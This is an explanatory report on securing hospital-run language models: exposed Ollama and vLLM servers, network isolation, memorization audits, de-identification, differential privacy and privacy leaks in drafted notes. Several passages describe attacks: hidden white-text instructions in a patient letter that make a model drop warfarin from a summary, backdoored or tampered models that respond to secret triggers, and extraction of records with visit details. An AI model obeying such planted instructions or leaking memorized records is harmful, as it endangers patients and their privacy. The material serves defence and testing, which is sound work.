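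A hospital should be stricter with semantic caches, which some systems add to save computing time. These store finished answers and return one whenever a new question is similar enough. A cache salt does not protect them because they match by similarity, not exact text. Questions about two patients who have pneumonia and take warfarin are similar, so the cache could return one patient's answer for the other. The safest choice is to turn it off for clinical notes.

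Retrieval indexes can also leak information between users. An index holds passages from records and lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Aroua and colleagues describe attacks that extract an index's contents by asking many questions, and others that reconstruct the original text from the numbers. Weak access controls and searches that return more passages than necessary make the first kind of attack easier. The article is a review with no new measurements, but it gives good reason to protect the index as strictly as the record. A hospital can check the clinician's access rights, as the Brussels assistant does, and also limit the search for a discharge summary to that patient's records.

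### Open servers and flawed software

Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting can expose it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

That total counts every server that was open at any point, and 36% of them appeared only once. The number open on a given day is much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* put it at 21,100 in about September 2025. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a blog post by insecurestack, used a different scanning service in April 2026 and found over 25,000, including 3,550 in Germany. SentinelLABS traced 56% of the servers it found to telecom networks, which include home connections, and could not classify almost a fifth. These scans show how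 often people who install such software leave it open, but not how many of the servers belong to hospitals.

An open server is far more dangerous when its software has a flaw. In May 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let an attacker read parts of the server's memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists other users' conversations among the data at risk in versions before 0.17.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10 for severity, partly because the attacker needs no login, and notes that the default setup is reachable only from the machine itself. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) estimates that the flaw affects over 300,000 servers. Scans found far fewer open servers on any one day, so many of the affected servers may be on private networks, where only someone already inside could reach them.

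Several flaws in vLLM could let a downloaded model run code on the server. Such a model can include program code as well as parameters, and vLLM has a setting meant to block that code. Versions from 0.10.1 sometimes ran it anyway. Nixpkgs Security Tracker describes code from a model's folder running as the server started, before any user had sent a request, until version 0.14.0. For two types of model, vLLM continued to ignore the setting until version 0.18.0 (NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*). NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* describes another way for a malicious model to run code, which works only if the server runs Python in its optimized mode. Version 0.22.0 fixed this flaw.

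Attackers could exploit other flaws through ordinary requests. Before version 0.14.1, a crafted image could let an attacker run code on the server (NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*). In versions 0.10.2 to 0.11.0, anyone with access to the model's programming interface could crash the server and possibly take it over (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*). A hospital needs at least version 0.22.0 to avoid all five flaws, and Abu Bakar's server was running 0.28.0 by September 2026.

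A hospital can update the software around a downloaded model often while keeping the model's parameters fixed. The updates can still slightly change the model's output, so after each one, staff should have the model redraft a fixed set of test notes and compare them with the old drafts.

Correct settings matter as much as updates. vLLM can require a key for requests, but the key covers only some of the server's web addresses. Through the others, someone without a key could generate text or pause the model. The vLLM project therefore recommends a reverse proxy, a program that receives all requests and forwards only those on an approved list. If the model runs on several machines, the traffic between them is unencrypted by default and needs its own isolated network. vLLM also loads its cache files without checking for tampering, so only the account that runs the software should have permission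 to change them.

### Bonn's design, step by step

Bonn's system runs on one server with eight processors in the hospital's data center. Its four components are proxies that control access, the chat program, vLLM with the model, and monitoring software. Each runs in a container, a sealed package that includes the program and everything it needs.

Nowak and colleagues assume that an attacker may already control one of the containers, and their design has five steps meant to stop patient text from leaving even then.

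1. The network has three zones. The entry zone contains the proxy and accepts connections only from the hospital's internal network. The internal zone contains the chat program and the model, and has no route to any other network. An optional exit zone contains the few connections the system needs to other hospital services, such as the staff directory that checks passwords.
2. The firewall of the host, the machine on which the containers run, blocks outgoing traffic. Because the rules sit outside the containers, an attacker who takes over the chat program does not thereby gain control of them.
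3. Each permitted connection leads to one fixed private address. The login check can contact the staff directory and nothing else.
4. Automated tests check the rules. They try to reach public addresses from inside the containers, compare the firewall's rules and open ports with the approved list, and confirm that the entry proxy rejects unlisted connections and outdated encryption.
5. Monitoring software keeps checking the isolation while the system runs. If a forbidden outgoing connection becomes possible, it shuts the containers down.

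The last step puts confidentiality ahead of availability. Doctors lose the drafting tool until someone finds the cause, so the hospital needs a plan for writing notes by hand at short notice.

The system passed all its tests, and the monitoring found no forbidden connections during the one-week pilot. The tests are good evidence that the rules work as written. The pilot is much weaker evidence, since nobody reported an attack that week that would have tested the defenses. Bonn has published the software and the tests, so other hospitals can run them on their own systems.

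The published threat table covers five scenarios:

| Threat | What the attacker tries | Bonn's main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious model files | Code hidden in a downloaded model sends out data | Isolated internal network, host firewall |
| Compromised software packages | A tampered component steals patient text | Host firewall, continuous monitoring of the isolation |
| The login bridge | Data leaves through the connection to the staff directory | A dedicated proxy, one fixed address, a check of the directory's certificate |
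| The web interface | A flaw in the chat program gives control of the server | Hardened entry proxy, minimal privileges for containers, host firewall |
| Stolen credentials | The attacker finds encryption keys or directory passwords on the disk | Secrets held only in memory, read-only files, few writable folders |

The flaws in vLLM show why the first defense doesn't rely on the software's own settings. A hospital that had set vLLM to refuse code from model files could still have run such code for months, and the firewall would have kept patient text from leaving.

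Even if the server's outbound connections are blocked, malicious code in a model file could still read prompts, delete chats or change drafts. A model can also cause harm without any added code. Aroua and colleagues describe models that perform normally on standard tests but give a wrong answer when the input contains a certain diagnosis code or phrase. Hospitals can reduce both risks by downloading models only from the original developer, comparing the files' checksums with the published ones, and choosing file formats that store only parameters.

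### What network isolation cannot stop

The threat table doesn't cover authorized employees who misuse their access. Suppose a nurse on another ward, who is Maria Engel's neighbor, pastes her record into the chat program to ask why she is in hospital. The request comes from a valid account on the hospital's own network, and nothing leaves the server. All five of Bonn's steps work as intended but don't prevent this breach of Engel's privacy.

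Record systems already log who opens which file, but a chat window weakens that protection because its log links a nurse's account to a conversation and not to the patient whose text she pasted. A drafting tool built into the record system can attach the patient number to every request, so the hospital can compare requests with the list of staff who treated that patient. The hospital should check mismatches by hand, because a doctor covering a night shift will often be missing from the list.

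The table also has no row for backups or for leaks through the shared cache. Nowak and colleagues present the five scenarios as a selection, so the hospital may well have measures for these too.

Hidden instructions are harder to contain. A model receives its instructions and the documents it should summarize as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a document as a command. An outside letter in Engel's file might contain an instruction to leave out her warfarin, written in white text on a white background. SentinelLABS found that 22% of the open Ollama servers could process images, which can also contain hidden instructions. It considers the most serious risk in its survey to be servers that can run programs or call other systems and lack a proper login.

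Nowak and colleagues argue that a system working only with internal clinical databases faces less of this risk because it processes trusted data, and that the firewall would block outgoing traffic if the system did follow a malicious command. They are right about the firewall, but the data is less trustworthy than they suggest, because a hospital's databases are full of text from outside, including referral letters, scanned forms and messages from patients. The firewall also cannot stop a malicious command from changing the note itself, for example by making the model leave warfarin out of Engel's summary, because that requires no outgoing traffic.

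A drafting system should not be able to run code, send messages or change the record. Adding such tools carries considerable risk. vLLM warns that its optional tool for running code has no network isolation by default, and that hidden instructions may influence the code the model writes. Software can convert incoming documents to plain text and flag any text a human reader could not see. The doctor's check against the sources remains the last defense, and it is most useful for medication lists and follow-up plans, where a missing line does the most damage. None of the sources cited here measured how often a hidden instruction changes a clinical note, so each hospital has to test its own system.

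### Tests a hospital can run

Staff should run these tests before the system handles any real record, and again after every update. The tests require two ordinary test accounts and an invented patient whose surname appears nowhere else in the hospital's data.

| Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Try to reach a public website from inside each container | Any reply |
| Scan the server from the internet, the guest wireless network and an ordinary ward computer | Any open port apart from the drafting program's encrypted one |
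| Send requests without a key to every web address the model server offers | Generated text, or a change in the server's state |
| Connect with an outdated version of encryption | The connection succeeds |
| Compare firewall rules, ports and container networks with the approved list | Any entry that nobody approved |
| Open a forbidden outgoing route on a test copy of the system | The containers keep running |
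| Compare installed versions with the public lists of flaws | A version older than the one with the fix |
| Draft a note for the invented patient, then search logs, monitoring data and error reports for the surname | The surname turns up in a place missing from the inventory |
| Search chats and backups for the surname after the deletion date | The surname is still there |
| Open one test account's chat from the other account | Any text from the chat |
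| Ask about the invented patient from an account without access to that record | Any detail, including a document's title |
| Send one long prompt from both accounts and time the replies | The second account gets a clearly faster first word |
| Add a letter with a hidden instruction to the invented patient's file | The draft follows the instruction |
| Open the invented patient's file from a ward that does not treat her | No alert reaches the privacy officer |

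Other traffic can hide the difference in the timing test, so staff should run it at night, use a new prompt for each of several dozen attempts, and compare the average times. They can also check vLLM's count of reused tokens, which shows directly whether the second account's prompt came from the cache.

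## Checking whether a model trained on patient records reveals them

A hospital can find and delete copies of patient text in logs, chats and backups. Training a model on that text leaves traces across billions of parameters, which staff can't search for a surname. To check for these traces, they have to prompt the trained model and compare its output with the patient notes. A hospital that runs a downloaded model without training it can skip this check, unless the developer trained the model on patient records.

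### Why clinical notes invite memorization

Training raises the probability that a model gives to each next token in the training text. From varied text, the model learns general patterns, such as that a dose often follows the word "warfarin." If one passage appears many times, its tokens can become so probable that the model reproduces the whole passage. A model that gives each of 30 tokens in a row a probability of 50% will write all 30 about once in a billion attempts. At 99% per token, it will do so about three times in four. Researchers often count a match of 30 tokens, roughly 20 words, as memorization because a match that long rarely happens by chance.

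Clinical notes are unusually repetitive. Doctors copy yesterday's note into today's and change a few lines, and templates supply the same normal findings for thousands of patients. Suppose Maria Engel spends six days in hospital, and ward staff copy the line about her daughter's alcohol dependence into a new note each day. If the hospital later trains a model with three passes through its notes, the model is trained on that line 18 times.

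Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* that medical models reproduce useful text from public sources, including drug instructions and care guidance, but also a lot of filler. Of 400 memorized passages they sampled from clinical guidelines, 192 were the same website disclaimer.

### What fine-tuning left in a model at Yale

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They gave each model the opening of a training record, let it continue the text, and looked for 30 consecutive tokens that matched the original.

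| Length of the opening | Llama 3, before and after fine-tuning | Med-Llama 3, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.0% → 2.3% | 0.0% → 4.6% |
| 100 tokens | 0.1% → 3.9% | 0.1% → 7.5% |
| 200 tokens | 0.7% → 17.3% | 1.0% → 22.3% |
| 300 tokens | 4.2% → 23.8% | 5.2% → 25.9% |
| 500 tokens | 7.2% → 28.2% | 8.8% → 30.5% |

The results range from 2% to 30% mainly because the openings differ in length. Few intruders would already have 500 tokens of a record, which is most of a page. The models scored up to 8.8% before fine-tuning, probably because notes contain stock phrases and repeat their own wording. With 500-token openings, fine-tuning therefore added about 22 percentage points.

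Across 10,000 responses, the fine-tuned Llama 3 reproduced 3,192 identifiers, or about one for every three records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. A model can guess some ages or copy them from the opening of the record. Some of the names may belong to doctors who signed reports, but a model is unlikely to produce hundreds of correct names by luck.

The researchers also read 200 responses that clearly overlapped with the records and found 128 sensitive details that their detection software had not flagged. Thirty were identifiers by the researchers' definition, but 23 of those were only the patient's gender, which HIPAA does not list as an identifier. Of the other 98, 19 were about substance use or similar history and 32 were about who had supplied the medical history, such as a daughter. The line about Engel's daughter is a detail of this kind, and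 de-identification software would probably leave it in because it contains no name or date.

Stopping training early only partly limits memorization. Med-Llama 3 was already copying much more by the third or fourth pass through the records, but its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh, when 7.5% of its responses reproduced a matching passage. By the tenth pass, that figure had risen to 11.6% and accuracy had fallen. A hospital can skip the last three passes without losing accuracy, but stopping sooner to reduce memorization further would make the diagnoses less accurate.

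Later training on other material doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues compared Meditron, a model further pretrained on medical literature and guidelines, before and after fine-tuning on exam questions. Of the 50-token guideline passages that at least one version reproduced, between 62% and 87% were reproduced by both, with the highest overlap when the models were given 500-token openings. Because the guidelines were public, this is only indirect evidence about patient notes.

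Continued pretraining also seems to cause more word-for-word copying than fine-tuning. Me-LLaMA's developers built it by further pretraining Llama 2, partly on de-identified intensive-care notes. It reproduced a 30-token passage from those notes in 15.3% of responses to 50-token openings, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2.

### An audit that starts from what an intruder knows

Most people who want to pry into a patient's record don't have its first page. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests what a model reveals to people who know much less. The team has published its code, and a hospital can follow the same procedure.

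Researchers continued pretraining the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small US family practices. The notes still contained names and dates. Every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses or events: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV and abortion.

The researchers wrote six prompts for each test patient, based on what an acquaintance, a pharmacist, a billing clerk or the holder of a leaked note might know. The model wrote a note of up to 1,000 tokens from each prompt. The researchers removed clues from the prompts, such as HIV drugs in a medication list, so that the model could not repeat a diagnosis from the prompt.

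To measure copying, they looked for 30-token matches between the generated note and the patient's own notes, merged overlapping matches into longer passages, and traced each passage to its source. They then searched all the training notes for each one, because text that appears in many patients' notes reveals little about any of them. They marked template text automatically, using a list of section headings and common phrases.

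A model can reveal a diagnosis without copying any sentences from patient records. The researchers therefore had GPT-5, on a secure service approved for patient data, judge whether each note revealed the diagnosis. A person checked 300 of these judgments and agreed with 85%, but 19 of the 51 positive ones were wrong, mostly because they relied on symptoms alone. A person also reviewed all 1,084 positive judgments based on symptoms alone and changed 890 to negative. A hospital that uses a locally run model as the judge should plan for at least as much manual checking.

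A correct diagnosis can also be a lucky guess, since some conditions are more common at certain ages or in one sex. For each diagnosis, the researchers therefore chose 200 patients whose notes were in the training data and 200 whose notes were not. About half of each group had the diagnosis, and the groups were similar in age, sex and number of notes. If the model does better on patients from the training data, the difference comes from memorization. A hospital planning such an audit needs to set aside the comparison patients before training.

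### What the audit found

When the prompt contained only public facts, the model copied 4.8% of each generated note from the patient's records. When it contained the first part of the patient's latest note, the model copied 85.6%. The largest jump came when the prompt contained visit details (the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, clinician and practice), many of which appear on an appointment reminder. With these, 95.9% of generated notes contained at least one copied passage, and the passages in those notes came from an average of 2.81 different source notes.

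The audit measures disclosure of diagnoses with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the model's output points more strongly to the diagnosis for a randomly chosen patient who has it than for a randomly chosen one who doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The published HIV figures for visit details are consistent with the model disclosing HIV for 31 of 49 patients who had it and wrongly attributing it to none of 13 patients who did not. A random pair of patients, one with HIV and one without, therefore has a 63% chance of being ranked correctly and a 37% chance of a tie, so the AUROC is 0.63 plus half of 0.37, or about 0.82.

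| What the prompt contains | Who might know it | AUROC, abortion | AUROC, HIV | Average AUROC, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | An acquaintance | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| The same facts and the name | An acquaintance | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same facts, the name and some medications | A pharmacist or a carer at home | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
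| Visit details | Billing staff, relatives, anyone with an appointment reminder | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Visit details and the reason for the visit | Someone with a leaked part of the note | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Visit details, the reason and the history of the illness | Someone with a larger part of the note | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

When given public facts, names or medication lists, the model did about as well for patients outside the training data as for those in it, so its predictions there relied on general patterns. When given visit details, its average AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data. The gap was 0.29 for abortion and 0.32 for HIV, and on HIV the model did no better than chance for patients outside the training data. The HIV gap is less certain because the HIV groups were less evenly matched by sex than the others.

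AUROC covers only the outputs that clearly affirm or deny the diagnosis, which for HIV was 62 of 200. About 91 of the 200 patients had HIV, and the model exposed roughly a third of them. The AUROC of 0.82 measures how reliable the model's output is when it addresses HIV, so a hospital should also calculate the share of patients exposed.

Much of the copied text is harmless. When visit details were included, 36% of the copied tokens were template text such as "negative for chest pain," and the share was about 87.5% in the section that lists symptoms by body system. About 45% of copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of over 8,000 patients. An audit that counts every match as a leak will therefore overstate the risk, although nearly two-thirds of the copied text was not template text.

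Passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient tended to come from the medical history, and 37.5% of them appeared in several of that patient's notes. This fits the suspicion that copying text from earlier notes into new ones strengthens memorization. Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a second model without the repeated text, so they could not measure the effect.

Other features of the study probably increased the measured leakage. The notes were identifiable, and the results come from the third pass through the data, although the model predicted unseen notes best after the first. The researchers also tested the model before any further training to turn it into an assistant. That training could suppress copied text or make the model more likely to answer prying questions. The audit covered only one model and one set of notes, so it shows that such leaks can happen but not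 how much another hospital's model would leak.

### How often a disclosed diagnosis is right

When the model disclosed HIV from visit details, it was right every time. An intruder who tried the same thing on ordinary patients would probably be wrong more often, because 45.5% of the test group had HIV, compared with 0.99% of the patients in the training data. Assume a model that discloses HIV for 60% of the patients who have it and wrongly for 1% of those who do not, and apply it to two groups of 10,000:

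| | 45.5% have HIV | 1% have HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with HIV | 4,550 | 100 |
| Correct disclosures (60%) | 2,730 | 60 |
| Patients without HIV | 5,450 | 9,900 |
| False disclosures (1%) | about 55 | 99 |
| Share of disclosures that are right | 98% | 38% |

The model is the same in both columns. In the second group, most of the people it labels as having HIV don't have it, because so few patients in that group have HIV that false alarms outnumber correct disclosures. This gives patients with HIV a little protection, since an intruder can't be sure a label is correct. But it also exposes patients without HIV to harm, because a neighbor who sees a false HIV diagnosis under Maria Engel's name may well believe it.

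The assumed 60% is close to the audit's 31 out of 49. The assumed 1% is harder to check. The audit found no false HIV disclosures with visit details, but only about 109 of the 200 patients did not have HIV. If the true rate were 1%, a group that size would still produce no false alarms about one time in three. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a hospital would need to test about 3,000 patients without the diagnosis and find no false alarms.

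### Protecting the patients in the training data

| Defence | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Not training on patient notes | Every patient, since no note enters the parameters | Some quality, depending on the task |
| Removing duplicates | Details that staff copied from note to note | Computing time, and a check that no useful text has gone |
| De-identification | Names, dates and other direct identifiers | Checking by hand, and clinical facts damaged by mistake |
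| Differential privacy | Every record, within a stated limit | Accuracy and longer training |
| Limiting queries and copies | Patients, against people without access to the model | Sharing the model with other hospitals |

Leaving patient notes out of training is the surest way to keep a model from revealing them. At the Swiss hospital in Aarau, examples in the prompt improved the drafts almost as much as fine-tuning did, so a hospital with similar results could reasonably decide against it. Fine-tuning helped the Yale models more, raising the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8% with Llama 3, and by over 10 points in cardiology and nephrology. Li and colleagues suggest retrieval as an alternative to fine-tuning.

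If a hospital trains a model on its notes, removing duplicate passages from the training data is an easy first step. Staff can keep the first appearance of each passage in a patient's file and delete later copies. Li and colleagues recommend this, and Ronaghi and colleagues cite earlier research that links repeated text to memorization, but neither team measured how much it helps with clinical notes. Removing duplicates also cannot protect a detail that a doctor wrote only once if the model memorized it.

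#### De-identification and its critics

*Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes two routes to de-identification under US law. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 listed elements, such as names and dates. Under Expert Determination, an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is minimal. Either route would probably weaken the attack that uses visit details, because names and birth dates would no longer appear beside medical histories in the training text.

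De-identification software misses some identifiers and wrongly removes other text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports on identifiers that both the software and the reference answers used to grade it had missed. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that faulty de-identification can change clinical facts. For example, a program that mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname would delete a diagnosis. De-identification also works less well for some demographic groups than for others.

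Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that a patient's illnesses, habits and circumstances point to the person even when de-identification software works perfectly. To test this, they removed the identifiers from 222,949 notes from a New York hospital and trained a small language model to infer six facts from the remaining text: sex, borough, year, month, neighborhood income and type of insurance. They then searched a list of patients for people who matched the inferred facts and picked one at random.

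In the best case, using the language model found the right patient 0.34% of the time, 37 times as often as guessing the most common value for each fact (0.0091%). The AUROC for predicting the borough alone was 0.59 from the diagnosis, 0.78 from the de-identified notes and 0.83 from the original notes, so removing the identifiers hid little about where patients lived.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues calculate that a 0.34% risk would expose more than 800,000 of the 278 million people in US cities. They assume that intruders have a complete list of each hospital's patients and notes with known answers to train on. Most intruders would have neither, which lowers the risk, though a determined one could raise it by using social media to narrow the list. The experiment still makes it hard to treat de-identified notes as anonymous.

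Rare combinations add to the problem. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half the notes in a large set from a Boston hospital contained a clinical term that appeared in no other note. The New York team wants access to such data to depend on the risk, and models trained on de-identified notes to receive the same protection as the notes. A hospital can adopt the second rule without waiting for a change in the law.

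#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Wu and colleagues give the standard definition. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here P is a probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) set the strength of the protection, with smaller values protecting more. Let D include Maria Engel's record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models that would reveal her warfarin dose in response to a certain prompt. Suppose a model trained without her record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so by luck. With her record and an ε of 2, the chance is at most 7.4 in 10,000, plus δ, which is often 1 in 100,000. With an ε of 6, the limit rises to about 400 in 10,000. The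 real risk is usually much lower than these limits.

Differentially private training software works out how each record would change the model's parameters, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise. The hospital has to decide what counts as one record. Patients in the Stanford audit had 14 notes each on average. If the software treats every note as a separate record, an ε of 2 per note becomes 28 for a patient with 14 notes, which is no protection in practice. The cap should therefore apply to all of a patient's notes together.

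The noise added for differential privacy can make a model much worse at its task. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models with one billion parameters to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. They measured performance with F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrong codes. Without differential privacy, the model scored 0.52. The best private score was 0.26 at an ε of 2 and 0.33 at an ε of 6. The method that scored best at an ε of 6 first trained larger private models and then used their output to train the small one, which took 38 to 49 hours instead of 3.

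Dufour and Duncan also tried to work out from each model's output whether a particular summary had been in its training data. Their attack had an AUROC of 0.57 on the unprotected model and about 0.5 on the private ones. The unprotected model therefore leaked little in this test, and protecting it would have lowered its score by a third to a half for a small reduction in leakage. A model that writes long text may leak more than one that only assigns codes.

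Other experiments found smaller losses. In *PrivMedChat* (2026), a private medical chatbot lost little on automatic scoring, though the private models tended to give the most common answer on a test of research questions. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) attributes most of the drop in performance to fine-tuning itself. On one set of clinical questions, a small Qwen model fell from 57.4% correct to 26.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 21.5% after fine-tuning with differential privacy. *DP-SelFT* (2026) improves the balance between privacy and performance by choosing which parts of the model receive the noisy updates, but it was not tested on clinical text.

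A hospital can also use private training to build a generator of artificial notes, then train the drafting model on those notes. Wu and colleagues report that models trained on their artificial notes performed about as well as models trained on real ones. Dufour and Duncan, who used a simpler generator, got an F1 of about 0.22 with artificial notes at every privacy setting they tested. None of these experiments had doctors judge summaries of real patients' stays, so it is unknown how much private training would reduce the quality of drafted clinical notes.

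#### Access to the model, and tampered base models

A hospital that trains a model on patient notes should guard the model's files as closely as the records. Anyone who copies the files can query the model without limits or logs. The network defenses that keep text from leaving the server also make the files harder to steal. The drafting program should accept only a patient's record and a fixed template, so that nobody can type in a neighbor's visit details and ask for a note. It can also compare each draft with the training notes and hold back any long passage that matches them but is in neither the prompt nor a template, though this will miss a diagnosis that the model has reworded.

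These limits prevent a hospital from sharing its trained model, but it can still share a version from before the training on patient records, as planned in the Seoul project.

An attacker who alters a base model's parameters before a hospital downloads it can make the model retain more of the data it is later trained on and release that data in response to a prompt only the attacker knows. An ordinary audit might never try that prompt. Hospitals should download base models from the original developer and compare checksums, and should not let outsiders query a model trained on patient data.

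### When the trained model counts as personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting personal data about people in the training data or obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the hospital or anyone else to obtain the data.

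The hospital has to document its case. The EDPB lists evidence that regulators can consider, including steps to limit the personal data in the training set, steps to make people harder to identify, and tests of the model's resistance to attacks. An audit like Stanford's would provide such tests. The model Stanford audited would very likely fail, since a few visit details were enough to extract passages from patients' notes.

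If a hospital cannot show that its model is anonymous, it should assume that the GDPR covers the parameters as well as the notes. It then needs a legal basis for keeping and using the model. Sending the model to a partner in the United States counts as a data transfer, and the theft of a copy could be a reportable breach. The opinion does not analyze the stricter rules for health data, which a hospital must also meet.

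If a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere that still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the hospital to have checked that the developer did not process those data unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, but it still applies to every patient record the hospital puts into a prompt.

The rules may become more specific. The EDPB took comments on its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) until 30 October 2026. According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'*, the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If regulators apply that approach to models, a university with no patient lists or visit details might be able to treat a hospital's model as anonymous, while the hospital would still have to protect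 it as personal data.

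## Keeping other people's private details out of the note

A hospital can secure its server and keep patient notes out of training but still expose other people's private details by recording them in a patient's note. For example, a man who comes in about his knee may mention that his brother has HIV or that a colleague belongs to a fringe party, and a model that drafts the visit note may include either fact. Even if the details are accurate and the model runs locally, many staff can then read them, and often the patient's family can too.

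The term contextual leak is based on contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. The theory treats privacy as information flowing according to the norms of its setting. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms under which it is shared. By this test, the line about Maria Engel's daughter belongs in the ward's notes but not in a summary for a home-care agency, because the recipient and the purpose are different.

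### A test with 420 consultations

In *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, Chim, Pearson and colleagues (2026), from Queen Mary University of London, NHS England and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how often language models include other people's private details in clinical notes. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite transcripts of ten scripted or role-played consultations so that the patient mentions something private about a child, parent, sibling or cousin, partner, friend, or someone from work or school. The private details covered seven topics: stigmatized physical illness, stigmatized mental illness, relationship history, religion, politics, sexuality and lifestyle. Combining the six relationships with the seven topics gave 42 versions of each consultation, or 420 in all. None of the added details mattered for the patient's care, so a good note would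 leave them all out.

Six models then drafted notes from every transcript. The basic prompt asked only for a clinical note. Other versions also told the model to include only information relevant to the patient's care, to use the standard four-part format (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), or to do both.

| Model | Free-form notes with a leak, without → with the instruction | Four-part notes with a leak, without → with the instruction | Right answers to questions about sharing |
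|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% → 22% | 27% → 13% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% → 8% | 26% → 9% | 83% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 28% → 20% | 28% → 21% | 88% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 36% → 33% | 24% → 18% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% → 2% | 14% → 7% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% → 6% | 20% → 7% | 100% |

The instruction helped every model, but only barely for Mixtral 8×22B with free-form notes. The four-part format reduced leaks from some open-weight models but increased them from both Claude models, possibly because the "subjective" part leads models to include family and social details. Facts about health and lifestyle leaked most often, and facts about sexuality least often.

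For the last column, the researchers asked each model whether a clinician may share such information through the patient's record, and counted only "no" as correct. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest, yet with the instruction it leaked the least of the four open-weight models. Mixtral 8×22B answered 93% correctly but leaked in a third of its free-form notes even with the instruction. Asking a model about privacy is therefore a poor substitute for reading its notes. The question was also ambiguous, since it left out that the facts were irrelevant, and doctors routinely record relatives' illnesses.

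A few drafts disclosed a private detail in a sentence saying it had been left out. For example, one included a statement that the patient's remarks about the mental health of "Lisa from accounting" were not relevant and did not appear in the note. Such sentences occurred in at most about 1% of notes in the main test, and software can catch many of them by searching for phrases like "not included."

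### How the researchers counted leaks

Software scored how close each sentence of a note was in meaning to a general question about the added topic, and any sentence that scored above a fixed threshold counted as a leak. A second program marked a leak as specific if it contained a name or a relationship, such as "his cousin." Specific leaks appeared in 18% of Llama 3.1 70B's free-form notes without the instruction and in 4% with it.

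A reviewer checked 100 leaks flagged by the detector and judged 86% of them to be real (its precision). From 100 cases the detector had not flagged, the reviewer estimated that it finds 84% of real leaks (its recall). The detector flagged 26% of the notes by Llama 3.1 70B, or about 109 of 420. At 86% precision, about 94 of those contain real leaks. If those 94 are 84% of all the notes with leaks, the true number is about 112. The false alarms and missed leaks nearly cancel out, so the 26% is about right.

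The low rates are less reliable, because false alarms make up more of the total when real leaks are rare. A difference between 3% and 6% is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to choose one model over another. All 420 transcripts also come from just ten consultations. The instruction's benefit is more certain, because it reduced specific leaks in all ten, by 7.2 percentage points on average.

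### A second pass over the draft

Chim and colleagues also tried giving the finished note back to the model for editing. In another approach, they let the model put miscellaneous remarks in an extra section called "Other," which ordinary software then deleted. The results for Llama 3.1 70B's four-part notes show what each method costs:

| Method | Any leak | Specific leak | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
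| No privacy instruction | 26% | 14% | 67% |
| Instruction to include only what is relevant to care | 9% | 2% | 65% |
| The same instruction, with an "Other" section that software deletes | 6% | 0% | 62% |
| Second pass to "preserve privacy" | 20% | 6% | 59% |
| Second pass to keep only what is relevant to care | 6% | 0% | 57% |

Asking for privacy in general terms worked badly because the model tended to make details vaguer instead of removing them, such as by changing "his mother" to "a family member." With Llama 3.1 8B, 33% of notes contained leaks after this request, compared with 27% with no privacy instruction. An instruction to remove all references to other people also worked less well than the one about relevance to care.

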